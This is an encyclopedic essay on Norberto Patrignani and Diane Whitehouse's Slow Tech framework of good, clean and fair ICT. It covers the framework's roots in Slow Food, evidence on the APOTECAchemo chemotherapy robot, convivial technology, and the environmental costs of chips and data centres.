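# Norberto Patrignani's "good, clean and fair" framework for information technology

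## How Slow Food's three words came to be applied to computers

Slow Tech is the proposal in computer ethics that information and communication technology (ICT), which includes computers, networks, software, data centres and the devices people use, should be good, clean and fair. Norberto Patrignani, who teaches computer ethics at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, developed it with Diane Whitehouse, a consultant on digital health policy and a founding partner of The Castlegate Consultancy in England. The publisher's notes on their book, *Slow Tech and ICT* (2018), list both as members of committees of the International Federation for Information Processing, and Patrignani as scientific adviser to the Loccioni Group, the Italian company whose hospital robot became one of the main examples of Slow Tech. The three words come from Slow Food, the Italian movement that Carlo Petrini founded.

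### Good, clean and fair food

Petrini started Slow Food in 1986 in Bra, a small town in Piedmont, as an association for food and wine. McNamee recalls in *How a McDonald's opening in Rome led Carlo Petrini* (2026) that a hamburger restaurant prompted him to start it. In a 2008 handbook, Slow Food lists its original aims as good food, gastronomic pleasure and a slow pace of life; concern for the planet came later. An international organisation followed in 1989. Petrini died in May 2026 aged 76, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Carlo Petrini, «un rivoluzionario che credeva nelle relazioni»*. Two months later, Sky TG24's *Slow Food compie 40 anni, l'eredità di Carlin Petrini* (2026) reported that the movement reached 161 countries.

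In Slow Food's declaration of quality, *Good, clean and fair*, "good" food has sensory qualities that a skilled taster can recognise. These qualities come from the producer's competence, the choice of ingredients, and methods that do not alter the product's natural properties. Patrignani and Whitehouse note in *Slow Tech: Towards Good, Clean and Fair ICT* (2013) that good food must also be a pleasure to eat. For Petrini, cooks achieve this by rediscovering local histories and old recipes.

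"Clean" requires every step from field to table (farming, stock breeding, processing, selling and eating) to preserve ecosystems and biodiversity and to protect the health of producers and consumers. Petrini's version also includes animal welfare.

The declaration defines "fair" as social justice: working conditions that respect people and their rights, appropriate pay, solidarity, and respect for cultural differences. A shorter statement, Slow Food's *Our philosophy*, adds that prices must be accessible to consumers while conditions and pay are fair to producers. These aims can conflict, because the farmer's pay is part of the price in the shop. The declaration also gives buyers some responsibility, calling the consumer a "co-producer" because what people buy influences what farmers and manufacturers make.

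### The manifesto of 2010

Patrignani first tried to apply Slow Food's ideas to computers in *Počasna tehnologija (Slow Tech)* (Patrignani, 2010), a manifesto that a Slovene journal published in translation. It recounts the history of Slow Food and suggests a similar change of outlook for high technology. The manifesto is built on "slower, deeper, sweeter", the Italian journalist and politician Alexander Langer's reversal of the Olympic motto "faster, higher, stronger". The phrase "good, clean and fair" does not appear in the manifesto.

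Patrignani was writing about the merging of computing with biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience, and gave examples for each word. A slower approach would keep a working computer in use by installing lighter, often open-source, software instead of replacing it every 18 months, as was usual. A deeper one would ask students for a traditional bibliography as well as a list of web pages. For the last word, which also translates as "gentler", the example is brain imaging. Patrignani argued that scans may help doctors classify an illness, but that people with mental illness need warm support and rich relationships with carers and friends, and that nobody should mistake the brain for the mind.

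A system to help old people at home, with sensors around the house and a link to a control centre, illustrates the whole triad. An engineer who thinks in Olympic terms will want faster communication protocols, the rules by which the centre and the home exchange messages. But a slow protocol works better for a person who moves and speaks slowly and finds a fast one frustrating. The "higher" design relies on superficial user profiles, so its interfaces do not suit what this particular person can do, whereas a deeper design would start from a detailed profile and fit the interface to the individual. The "stronger" design keeps its user under constant watch and has no off switch, while the gentler one can be turned off, which respects the person's privacy, dignity and right to be left alone.

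The case is hypothetical, and Patrignani reports no trial. Engineers could still use its point that a faster machine can give slower or worse service when one of its components is a person. Patrignani also leaves a conflict unresolved. The detailed profile requires a lot of personal data, but the off switch exists so that people can withhold it. The same article warns that sensors of this kind could lead to an "Orwellian" society, but gives no rule for how much data a designer should collect.

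Patrignani anticipated that a call to slow technology down would be compared to the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked machinery in the 1810s. The manifesto described the Luddites as opposed to automation in general. Patrignani instead questioned the speed of automation and its consequences for the planet and for people's lives, and the manifesto opposed using high technology to make every process faster, from chip production to the handling of personal data. The distinction is coherent, but it protects him less than it seems to, because firms often automate in order to go faster, so a critic of speed will end up objecting to a fair amount of automation. The manifesto also objected to systems without an off switch, which would be just as objectionable if they ran slowly.

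### From conference paper to book

Petrini's three words replaced Langer's in June 2013, when Patrignani and Whitehouse presented a joint paper at the ETHICOMP computer ethics conference in Kolding, Denmark. They later counted the paper as their first article on Slow Tech, a count that omits Patrignani's earlier manifesto.

Patrignani and Whitehouse started with what each word means for food and looked for an equivalent in computing. Good food involves all the senses, so they asked whether using a computer could also be enjoyable. They concluded that it could, provided designers accept that people forget, become distracted and grow old. Clean food harms neither the environment nor health, and clean ICT would likewise harm neither, from raw materials to waste. Fair ICT, they argued, should respect the human rights, self-esteem, health and safety of the workers who make the equipment and of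 its users.

Petrini's words lost some of their meaning when applied to computers. The old recipes and local traditions behind good food have no obvious equivalent in microchips, and the authors replaced them with human-centred design. Affordability, half of what Slow Food means by "fair", is missing from their definition of fair ICT, although they mention it when they explain fair food. By 2015 they were treating low prices mainly as a sign of a problem, arguing that ICT was cheap because workers' quality of life suffered. That may well be right about factories, but it leaves the framework with little to offer people who cannot afford a computer.

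The 2013 paper also adds openness to the idea of fairness. Fair ICT "means open ICT": standards, software and hardware that anyone may study and build on, as anyone may write a new application on top of the internet's basic protocols. A closed product reserves that opportunity for its owner. The paper also says that openness helps local high-tech companies to form, which is perhaps its closest parallel to Slow Food's preference for local produce.

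Three Italian cases illustrated the argument. The first was Green@Hospital, a European pilot that aimed to cut hospitals' energy consumption by 20 per cent through better monitoring and control, and whose sites included the university hospital of Ancona. The second was the typewriter and computer maker Olivetti under Adriano Olivetti, whom the authors admired for combining profit with social responsibility and beauty. The third was Loccioni's hospital robot, which prepares cancer drugs. The authors said they chose Italian examples because Slow Food began in Italy and because one of them knew these cases well. The cases are weak evidence, since the energy pilot had started only in spring 2012 and the paper could report only its target, while Olivetti's best years were half a century in the past.

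A second conference paper, Patrignani and Whitehouse's *From Slow Food to Slow Tech* (2013), followed within weeks, in Prague in July. It argued that people were finding it harder to cope with the accelerating speed of ICT, and that society had been seduced by it.

The version that other scholars were most likely to encounter appeared in May 2014 in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*. In *Slow Tech: a quest for good, clean and fair ICT*, Patrignani and Whitehouse (2014) proposed Slow Tech as a new "design paradigm". They argued that before building a system, designers should take a long-term view of whether the technology is desirable and socially important, how it affects the environment, and how the workers who manufacture it fare. Their method, which they described as "qualitative discourse", was to argue from the limits of the human body, the limits of the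 planet and the interests of everyone a decision affects, using three scenarios as case studies. This kind of argument can show that designers have been ignoring something, but not that systems designed in the new way turn out better, and they did not present it as a test.

In the article, the authors asked universities to redesign the education of computer scientists and engineers to include the social and ethical implications of computing. They wrote that only a few countries, such as the UK, had done this at the time. They expected graduates of such courses to work more easily in interdisciplinary teams. They also asked professional associations to bring a code of ethics, or training in ethical analysis, into their members' careers, and wanted users and policy makers to join researchers, designers and industrialists in a wider conversation.

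Whitehouse and Patrignani (2014) presented *Computers, Time and Speed* at a conference in Turku, Finland, in July 2014. The paper used five cases, including sites in Finland and on the Norwegian island of Svalbard, to question the assumption that speed is always necessary. Early the next year, *The clean side of Slow Tech* (Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2015) reviewed research on the environmental side of the framework. In August, *Slow Tech: a roadmap for a good, clean and fair ICT* (Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2015) assigned tasks to universities, vendors, governments and users, and outlined a checklist. The book brought this work together. Palgrave Macmillan published it electronically in November 2017 and in hardback in February 2018.

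### Three limits and a shifting vocabulary

Patrignani and Whitehouse state the framework most neatly in the roadmap article, where they match each word to a set of limits. The limits of human beings lead to good ICT, those of the planet to clean ICT, and those of the value chain to fair ICT. A value chain is everyone and every step involved in a product, from mining and manufacture to use and disposal.

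The idea of limits fits "good" and "clean" better than "fair". Human attention and the earth's stock of metals are finite, but a company can go on underpaying people in its value chain for a long time. The limit there is the moral claim that nobody should treat workers in certain ways. The authors have not included this limit consistently. In 2013 they wrote only of the limits of the planet and of human beings. Early in 2015 they added the "working conditions" of people in the supply chain, and that August they gave the value chain limits of its own, but by 2019 they were again starting from the planet and human beings.

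The adjectives they pair with the three words have moved about as well:

| Source | Good | Clean | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Food, on food | Flavoursome, healthy, of high quality | Production does no harm to the environment | Accessible prices; fair conditions and pay |
| Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2013 | Human-centred | Respectful of the planet | Respects workers and users; open |
| Patrignani and Whitehouse, August 2015 | Limits of human beings | Limits of the planet | Limits of the value chain |
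| Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2018 book | Human-centred | Environmentally sustainable | Respects the human rights of all workers |
| Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2019 | Socially desirable | Environmentally sustainable | Socially acceptable |

The papers seem to use "socially desirable" for both "fair" and "good". The abstract of the 2014 article describes good, clean and fair technologies as "human centred, environmentally sustainable and socially desirable", so that, read in order, "socially desirable" means "fair". Later in the same abstract, desirability comes first, in the position of "good", followed by environmental impact and the treatment of workers. Patrignani and Whitehouse (2019), in *Slow Tech: Towards an ICT for the Anthropocene Age*, quoted that later sentence as their definition, calling a good ICT "socially desirable" and a fair one "socially acceptable". Openness also moved,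 from fair in 2013 to good in 2019. A popular phone from an abusive factory might therefore count as socially desirable in the 2019 sense, but not in the sense of the 2014 list, if the phrase there means fair. Comparing the papers by what each word covers (the user, the environment, the worker) is more reliable than comparing them by the adjectives.

A second source for the framework is René von Schomberg's work on responsible research and innovation. In a 2011 publication for the European Commission, he defined it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive to each other". Together they consider whether the innovation process and the products that reach the market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society.

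In 2013 Patrignani and Whitehouse treated von Schomberg's three criteria as an addition to good, clean and fair. Together with Langer's slower, deeper and sweeter, these made "a further six dimensions" that Slow Tech might adopt later. Patrignani gradually stopped treating von Schomberg's criteria as separate from his own, and his doctoral thesis, *Teaching Computer Ethics*, presents good, clean and fair ICT as a more precise form of them.

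Good, clean and fair match von Schomberg's terms only loosely. For von Schomberg, ethical acceptability applies to an innovation as a whole and could cover surveillance or weapons as easily as wages, but as a synonym for "fair" it covers only the people in the supply chain. Von Schomberg was also defining a process, whereas good, clean and fair describe a product and how people make it. The authors saw their own contribution to this literature as an awareness of limits. Langer had used "socially desirable" earlier, with a different meaning. In the title of Langer's 1994 speech, *We will only get ecological change when it appears to be socially desirable*, desirability is a condition of success, because people will not change how they live unless the change attracts them.

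In the roadmap article, the authors wrote that nobody should take good, clean and fair for the highest values in a larger hierarchy, because the three are "simply the transposition" of ideas about food.

### Other uses of the name

*Conversations need time*, the introduction to Patrignani and Whitehouse's 2018 book, lists three earlier uses of "slow" to describe technology. The best known is the "slow technology" of Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström, whose 2001 article was subtitled *Designing for Reflection*. They were concerned with technology that gives its user room for reflection and mental rest. This overlaps with good ICT, since in both, a device need not always save time. But it has no counterpart to clean or fair, so a device could encourage reflection and still contain metal from a mine that employs children. Timo Kopomaa used the term in 2007 for the social and cultural effects of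 mobile phones. In *Slow-Tech: Manifesto for an Over-Wound World* (2009), Andrew Price argued that modern products were too fragile to cope when something goes wrong.

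## Good: designing for human limits, with a hospital robot as the example

One of the human limits that good ICT respects is that people think more slowly than computers, so a faster system does not necessarily improve its user's life. In their 2015 roadmap, Patrignani and Whitehouse asked designers to balance the growing speed of ICT against the limited speed at which people process information. They found an early statement of the idea in Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the ELIZA chatbot in the 1960s and later criticized his own field. When he accepted an award from a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing in 1991, Weizenbaum said the key question was the control of time. Some decisions need more time than the pace of computers and telecommunications allows.

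Weizenbaum's remark is about who sets the pace. A computer that finishes a calculation in a millisecond does no harm if its user has a week to think about the answer, but people are harmed when a system, or an employer who relies on it, requires them to respond at the machine's speed. Patrignani and Whitehouse warned about this kind of pressure in 2013, writing that being "always on" turns life into nothing but "doing", with no time left for "being". They cited a 2012 survey in which only 1 per cent of organisations set aside days or times without email. In *Le meraviglie dell'intelligenza artificiale generativa?* (2026), Nardelli writes that generative AI may add to the pressure on people whom smartphones and social networks already keep constantly connected, and that further acceleration could damage their mental health.

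The roadmap article also borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Patrignani and Whitehouse describe fast thinking as a quick response to threats and other stimuli, mostly visual, that does not need deep memories. Slow thinking gives the brain time to connect memories and concepts. They argue that pictures, videos and short messages suit fast thinking, while slow thinking needs silence, long texts, writing and speech. The distinction supports their case less well than Weizenbaum's remark does. Kahneman was describing how people reach judgements, not classifying media, and Patrignani and Whitehouse offer no experiment in which short messages made anyone reason worse. Users also sometimes need fast thinking. A nurse, for example, should recognise an alarm without having to reflect on it.

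Weizenbaum also gave Patrignani a limit on what to hand over to machines. In a Milan talk, *La tecnologia non e' un destino*, Patrignani (2019) repeated Weizenbaum's view that deciding is a computation that someone can program, whereas choosing comes from judgement and makes us human. He wanted computer professionals to take responsibility for saying what machines can and cannot automate, and one of his examples was the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 Max. The distinction is hard to apply because the same task, such as working out a drug dose, may be simple arithmetic for one patient and a matter of judgement for another.

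### What good ICT requires

By 2019, Patrignani and Whitehouse had a list of practical requirements:

- Users work with designers in joint teams. This is participatory design.
- The system suits people of differing abilities. "Design for all" asks for simple controls, tolerance of mistakes and little physical effort, among other things.
- The system is safe, which is hardest to achieve where fragile software plays a central role.
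- Designers build in privacy from the start.
- People know what data others hold about them, control its storage and use, and can have it erased. The authors call this "habeas data".
- People use less ICT and find a balance between time online and time offline.
- Schools teach pupils to cope with a flood of information.

Participatory design differs from the other requirements because it determines who takes part in the design, while the others restrict what the participants may decide. The two can conflict. If the users of a messaging system ask for constant notifications, giving them what they want would fit participatory design but not the requirement about time offline. The authors do not say which should prevail.

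### The robot that prepares cancer drugs

Their best example of good ICT is APOTECAchemo, Loccioni's hospital robot. Many cancer drugs are cytotoxic, meaning they kill cells. A wrong dose can seriously harm the patient, and the drugs can cause cancer in staff who handle them. Technicians usually prepare each dose by hand in a ventilated cabinet, drawing the drug into a syringe and injecting it into an infusion bag. With the robot, a technician only loads the materials and removes the finished bags. The machine identifies each vial by its appearance, height and weight, and a robotic arm prepares the dose in a closed chamber. The robot then weighs the product and rejects it if the amount of drug differs from the prescription by more than 10 per cent.

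According to Patrignani and Whitehouse, nurses and clinicians from several local hospitals helped develop the robot through a dedicated forum. Bufarini, Marinozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Safe and integrated onco-hematology workflow*, also describe a partnership between Loccioni and the university hospital of Ancona, though two of the five authors worked for the company. None of this shows what the nurses changed. An account of one feature that engineers added or dropped at the nurses' request would be better evidence of participatory design than the forum's existence.

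Patrignani and Whitehouse concluded that the robot "is good, clean, and fair". They called it good because its designers aimed at the safety of patients and nurses and because users took part. They called it clean because Loccioni had won a national innovation award and an environmental award in 2010, and fair because the company had shown a strong sense of social responsibility. The evidence for the last two judgements concerns the company rather than the robot. An award to Loccioni doesn't show how much energy the robot uses or what it is made of. The firm's treatment of its staff in Italy is little evidence of how the workers who made the robot's electronics were treated, and Patrignani and Whitehouse include those workers in their definition of fair ICT. They took their description of the robot's benefits from Loccioni's website, and by 2018 Patrignani was an adviser to the company.

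### What hospitals measured

The safety claims can be checked against later studies. Iwamoto, Morikawa and colleagues prepared 20 bags of each of two drugs by robot and 20 by hand at a Japanese hospital, then weighed them (*Performance evaluation of the compounding robot, APOTECAchemo, for injectable anticancer drugs*, 2017). One of the authors worked for Loccioni. OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital that bought the robot in 2016, ran its own tests. Geersing, Klous and colleagues measured the drug concentration and weight of 80 bags there (*Robotic compounding versus manual compounding of chemotherapy*, 2025). Werumeus Buning, Geersing and Crul wiped surfaces, gloves and the outside of 160 bags to find out how much of the drugs escaped (*The assessment of environmental and external crosscontamination in preparing ready-to-administer cytotoxic drugs*, 2025). Geersing, Pourahmad and colleagues timed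 the work at three Dutch hospitals (*Analysis of production time and capacity for manual and robotic compounding scenarios*, 2025). The times and costs below are from one of them, Amsterdam UMC.

| Measure | Robot | By hand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean dose error by weight, fluorouracil | 0.83% | 1.20% | Iwamoto and colleagues |
| Mean dose error by weight, cyclophosphamide | 0.52% | 1.70% | Iwamoto and colleagues |
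| Mean dose error by concentration, methotrexate | 1.70% | 0.96% | Geersing and colleagues |
| Mean dose error by concentration, cyclophosphamide | 6.1% | 5.2% | Geersing and colleagues |
| Bags more than 10% off by concentration | 4 of 40 | 9 of 40 | Geersing and colleagues |
| Bags with drug on the outside | 3 of 80 | 3 of 80 | Werumeus Buning and colleagues |
| Contaminated samples from surfaces and gloves | 24% | 9% | Werumeus Buning and colleagues |
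| Time to prepare one dose | 5 min 57 s | 5 min 4 s | Geersing and colleagues |
| Time per dose for the whole process | 6 min 44 s | 9 min 48 s | Geersing and colleagues |
| Labour cost per dose | €5.21 (robot and manual work combined) | €13.18 | Geersing and colleagues |

The robot is about as accurate as a careful technician. It was more accurate in the Japanese study, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two drugs. In Amsterdam, Geersing and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they measured concentration, although the robot's methotrexate doses varied less. Their technicians knew that someone would check the bags, which may have made the manual work better than usual.

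The Amsterdam test also exposed a weakness in the robot's safety check. All 80 bags were within the 10 per cent limit by weight, but 13 were outside it by concentration. Geersing and colleagues suspected that some cyclophosphamide had broken down in storage or had never fully dissolved. Scales cannot detect either problem, so the robot would have passed the four faulty bags it had prepared.

The evidence that the robot reduces staff exposure is stronger for the bags than for the work area. In *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation*, a review of 14 studies of such robots, Shin, Koo and colleagues (2023) pooled four that tested whether APOTECAchemo left drug on the outside of bags, which matters to the nurses who handle them. The odds of contamination were 82 per cent lower with the robot, but Loccioni employees co-wrote at least two of the four studies. For the work area,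 the pooled result leaned towards manual preparation but was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Werumeus Buning and colleagues found the most residue inside the robot, under the device that dispenses the drug. The closed chamber shields technicians from this residue until they have to clean the machine. OLVG had cleaned the robot with alcohol at the end of each day, as the user manual instructed, but some drug remained. The hospital then added a protective mat and a weekly wash with soapy water, both already part of its procedure for preparing drugs by hand, and adjusted the robot's settings for cyclophosphamide. In the next test, on 18 bags, the researchers found no residue on the bags or on any surface after cleaning. Much of the safety that Patrignani and Whitehouse credited to the design therefore depends on how a hospital runs the machine. Robots can also introduce new errors. Shin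 and colleagues mention a study of 7,384 APOTECAchemo preparations in which staff had to add missing drug by hand 85 times.

The timings fit the argument about speed rather well. The robot takes longer than a technician to prepare one dose, but it saves time overall because it removes steps such as collecting materials and doing calculations. At another of the three hospitals, Geersing and colleagues found that technicians guided by software needed only four seconds more per dose than the robot for the whole process, so a hospital can gain most of the speed without buying a robot. The labour saving also leaves out the robot's price. OLVG bought the robot mainly to spare its technicians repetitive movements, which can injure them. This is a better example of designing for human limits than any of the framework's own examples.

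There is also some evidence that the robot is "clean". In Universiteit Leiden's *Let the robot lend a hand in the pharmacy* (2025), Geersing estimates that the robot's more efficient use of vials could save an average of €45,000 a year for each drug, and says that staff need less protective clothing. These savings concern waste in the pharmacy, and a full assessment would also have to count the environmental impact of making, running and scrapping the robot. The argument that the robot is "fair" still depends on Loccioni's reputation.

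### Olivetti and the meaning of openness

Patrignani and Whitehouse's historical model, the Olivetti company, helps explain why they judge a product by the character of its maker. Adriano Olivetti ran his family's company in Ivrea until his death in 1960. Patrignani and Whitehouse cite among its achievements the transistor-based Elea 9003 computer of 1959, Le Corbusier's electronics centre of 1962 and the P101 desktop computer of 1965. The last two came after Adriano's death, so they are evidence of a company culture more than of one man's decisions. Patrignani knew that culture first-hand, since he worked in Olivetti's research division from 1974 to 1999, according to the Università di Genova's flyer for the lecture *IA e tecnologie conviviali* (2025). The example shows that a profitable firm can take beauty and social purpose seriously, but it doesn't show that every product of such a firm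 is good, clean and fair.

Openness is harder to place among the three words, as its move from "fair" to "good" suggests. In 2013 Patrignani and Whitehouse gave the example of Arduino, a small circuit board whose design anyone may copy and adapt, and cited an estimate that open-source software was worth €456 billion a year to the European Union's economy. In 2019 they still valued openness for much the same reason, that it allows more people to innovate and so benefits the economy. But by then "fair" covered only the people who make the equipment, and openness does little for workers on an assembly line.

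Openness could reasonably be placed under either "good" or "fair". It is fair because it spreads power and opportunity among users and small companies, and good because people can adapt an open tool to their needs. But it doesn't follow from any of the three limits in the roadmap, since an open program can be modified until it exhausts its users, while a closed one may suit them perfectly. The boundary between "good" and "fair" is clear when "good" refers to the user's experience and "fair" to the worker's conditions, but it is less clear when the question is who controls a technology, because the framework has no separate word for power. For example, the paper that equates fair ICT with open ICT also calls the hospital robot APOTECAchemo fair, without addressing whether hospitals could study or change its software.

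### Convivial technology and the 2025 lecture on AI

Control became Patrignani's main subject when he turned to AI. In *IA e tecnologie conviviali*, a lecture at the University of Genoa on 15 December 2025, Patrignani (2025) argued that AI centralised in large technology companies is socially, ethically and environmentally unsustainable. He called it a technology of domination and the main instrument of war in the twenty-first century. His evidence included autonomous weapons, companion chatbots, the electricity that data centres use and the people who label training data. He also showed a ranking of the world's ten most valuable companies, eight of which make chips, devices, software or online services. The ranking is good evidence that power is concentrated, but it does not show that the arrangement cannot last, and he often seems to use "unsustainable" to mean "wrong".

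Patrignani instead proposed "convivial technologies", which are open, community-based, decentralised tools that people control and that work with other systems. The philosopher Ivan Illich used "convivial" in a similar sense in the 1970s. Most of Patrignani's examples replace familiar services, such as OpenStreetMap for Google Maps, PeerTube for YouTube, Jitsi for Zoom and Nextcloud for Google Drive. Some meet only part of the definition. For example, the messaging app Signal, which he offered as a replacement for WhatsApp, publishes its code, but one organisation runs the service.

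He wanted AI to use small models that run locally. His best example is Kaituhi, a project in which a group of Māori women in New Zealand built automatic transcription for their language and kept the data within the community. It meets several requirements of good ICT because the users shaped the system and control their data. He also pointed to language models that run on a laptop, the open language model Apertus, and low-energy systems that diagnose faults in electric motors. In another example, software compares an engine's vibration and noise with a model of how the engine works, and traces the fault to one fuel injector.

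Running a model locally keeps the user's data on the user's own hardware, but it does not make the model a community project, because training a capable one usually takes the resources of a large company or a state. Large companies can also take control of open designs. One of the lecture's sources for small-scale computing reported that the chip maker Qualcomm was buying Arduino, the framework's example of open hardware in 2013.

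Patrignani also made two claims about what AI can do, and both have held up poorly. On one slide he wrote that "no results" were visible in 2025, citing a report by MIT's NANDA project that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI projects produced no value. This overstated the report, since the other 5 per cent brought returns. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, although economists had yet to agree on how much it had raised productivity in the wider economy.

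The second claim came from the physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate, whom Patrignani quoted as saying that AI does not observe, verify or replicate, and only calculates the most probable answer from existing data. Gross considered this an insurmountable barrier between AI and science. The lecture included a counterexample, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the structure of proteins. During 2026, AI systems proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, in some cases with proofs that a computer could check line by line. These results refute the idea that AI can only repeat what is already in its data, but they do not refute all of Gross's point for experimental physics, because mathematics does not require laboratory observation.

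Patrignani's argument did not need either claim. Weizenbaum asked whether people ought to hand a task to a machine, and that question is most pressing when the machine can do the task well. Centralisation is also a more pressing concern when the technology works, because owning a useless technology would give a few companies little power over anyone.

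## Clean: the environmental cost of a computer from chip to waste

Clean ICT concerns harm that a computer's user rarely sees, because much of it happens before they buy the machine or after they throw it away. Whitehouse and Patrignani emphasized this part of the framework in their five case studies of 2014, and *The clean side of Slow Tech* (2015) is devoted to it. In that paper, Patrignani and Whitehouse ask whether the raw materials for production will last, whether ICT in use saves more energy than it consumes, and what to do with the waste when people discard equipment.

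### Production: the 1.7-kilogram microchip

Patrignani and Whitehouse write that making one gram of memory chip takes 850 grams of chemicals and fossil fuels, and one gram of processor 3,440 grams. They cite the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, an American campaign group. Patrignani had already used the first ratio in *Is the ICT Infrastructure Future Proof?*, where he and Iordanis Kavathatzopoulos of Uppsala University wrote that a 2-gram chip needs about 1.7 kilograms of fuel and chemicals. They put the ratio for a car at only 2 to 1.

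The memory-chip figure comes from a life-cycle study by Williams, Ayres and Heller (2002), *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip*. They added up what it took to make and run a 32-megabyte chip weighing 2 grams: 1,200 grams of fossil fuel for production, 440 grams to power it in a home computer for four years, and 72 grams of chemicals. The total is about 850 times the chip's weight, or about 630 times without the fuel for using it.

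Even so, 630 is a minimum. Chip makers need extremely pure chemicals, but Williams and colleagues had no data on the energy needed to purify them, so they used figures for ordinary industrial grades. They estimated that a plausible allowance for purification would raise the fuel used in production from 1,200 to 2,300 grams and the ratio to nearly 1,200. They also excluded 32 kilograms of water and 700 grams of gases, mainly nitrogen, from the total. Their article gives a ratio only for the memory chip, so it does not support the figure for processors.

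Comparing products by weight is also questionable. Farhang Shadman, who directed a partly industry-funded research centre on cleaner chip manufacturing, told Salon (2002) that any high-technology product would look bad on this measure. His objection is fair, because a chip takes hundreds of times as much fuel per gram to make as a car, but a whole car takes 1,500 to 3,000 kilograms of fuel, over a thousand times as much as one chip. Heller, who co-wrote the study, asked what the chip was replacing, since it might be something worse, such as a vacuum tube.

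Nearly three quarters of the fuel went into producing the chip rather than running it. Phones show this even more clearly. In *The Challenge of ICT Long-Term Sustainability*, Patrignani (2017) cites an estimate that manufacturing 7.1 billion smartphones took about 700 terawatt-hours (each a billion kilowatt-hours), or roughly 100 kilowatt-hours per phone. Charging a phone takes about 5 kilowatt-hours a year, so making one uses about as much energy as charging it for 20 years, leaving aside networks and data centres. Keeping a phone for longer will therefore usually save more energy than buying an efficient new one.

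### Moore's law on a finite planet

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles regularly, every 18 months in Patrignani's version. His case against it starts from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report in which Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers argued that material growth cannot continue for ever on a finite planet. Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos add that chips have needed a growing range of materials to keep up with the law. They cite Yale researchers who counted 11 major elements in the chips of the 1980s and about 60 by 2010. Each generation of chips also makes the previous one look obsolete, so people buy and discard more devices. Once the metals are scattered among billions of devices, recyclers can recover only some of them, at rising cost.

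This is a good argument against endless growth in the number of devices, but Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, which can increase without a matching increase in material. *Moore's Law and ICT Innovation in the Anthropocene*, by Bol, Pirson and Dekimpe, uses the term "relative decoupling" because the number of transistors grew far faster than the use of silicon. Total greenhouse gas emissions from ICT still rose, from almost nothing in the mid-twentieth century.

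Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos write that most of the 60 elements are rare earths, but there are only 17 rare earths. Patrignani later reported that the remaining supply of indium, a metal used in screens, would last 14 years. Such estimates usually divide known reserves by current consumption. They are a poor guide to when a metal will run out, because reserves grow when prices rise or miners find new deposits.

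In *Is the Post-Turing ICT Sustainable?*, Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos (2012) suggested slowing the market's product cycles and returning to the Soesterberg principle, which a transatlantic network for clean production adopted in 1999. It asks that each new generation of electronics bring proportional improvements in environmental impact, health, safety and social justice. Taken literally, this is very demanding, since doubling every 18 months means a hundredfold improvement in ten years.

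### Use: potential savings and achieved savings

ICT can also save energy, for example by replacing a journey with a video call. Patrignani and Whitehouse took their figures from the Global e-Sustainability Initiative, an industry body, which estimated in 2012 that ICT would emit 1.27 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 in 2020 and reduce emissions elsewhere by 9.1 gigatonnes, about seven times as much. Patrignani and Whitehouse concluded that the balance looked positive, but asked how to count the emissions from building the equipment and handling its waste.

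The 1.27 gigatonnes was a forecast of what ICT would emit, while the 9.1 was an "abatement potential", meaning what the rest of the economy could avoid emitting by adopting the technology widely. A factory that could save energy with better software counts towards the potential even if it never installs any. Digitalisation and dematerialisation, such as sending an electronic document instead of a paper one, made up only 6 per cent of the potential, about 0.5 gigatonnes, which is less than half of ICT's own forecast emissions. By 2017 Patrignani was citing a newer industry estimate of 12.1 gigatonnes saved by 2030 against 1.25 emitted, provided ICT was "appropriately developed and applied".

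Forecasts of energy savings from AI depend on the same condition. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that known uses of AI could save 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies and governments overcome the barriers to wider use. Energy companies told the agency that the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills.

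Efficiency gains can also save less than expected, because they make a service cheaper or easier to use and people then use more of it. The part of the saving lost this way is called the rebound effect. If new software halves the energy needed for a task, but people then do the task 50 per cent more often, total energy use falls by only a quarter, so half of the expected saving is lost. If they do it more than twice as often, total use rises.

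Efficiency and total energy use can rise together, as they have in AI. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. More people are using AI, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Some of this growth would have happened without the efficiency gains, so not all of it is a rebound effect.

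Green@Hospital, the hospital energy pilot that Patrignani and Whitehouse chose as an example in 2013, was then aiming for a saving of 20 per cent. Its *Final report* gives a measured saving of 15.4 per cent "in the selected areas" of four hospitals in Italy, Spain and Greece. The hospital in Ancona, for example, fitted LED lights, presence sensors and smart controllers in some departments and changed how it cooled its data centre. The one in Mollet, near Barcelona, adjusted the ventilation of its operating theatres according to the level of particles in the air.

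The project's partners described the savings as "exceeding the expectations", although 15.4 per cent is at the bottom of the 15 to 20 per cent range they had predicted. The saving for each hospital as a whole must have been smaller, because most of the building was outside the trial. Some of the saving also came from better light bulbs rather than from ICT. The project was coordinated by a company in the Loccioni Group, which makes the robot discussed above. The trial is still better evidence than the industry's estimates, because engineers installed the systems in working hospitals and monitored them there.

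### The forecast of one fifth of the world's electricity

The clearest failure in the case for clean ICT is Patrignani and Whitehouse's 2019 forecast that the industry would use 20 per cent of the world's electricity by 2025. In the same sentence, they gave the same share for data centres alone. They cited two news articles from 2017, one of which is reproduced in the Electricity Forum's *'Tsunami of data' could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025*. In that article, Andrae, a researcher at the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, expected the industry's demand to rise from 200–300 TWh a year to 1,200 or even 3,000 TWh by 2025.

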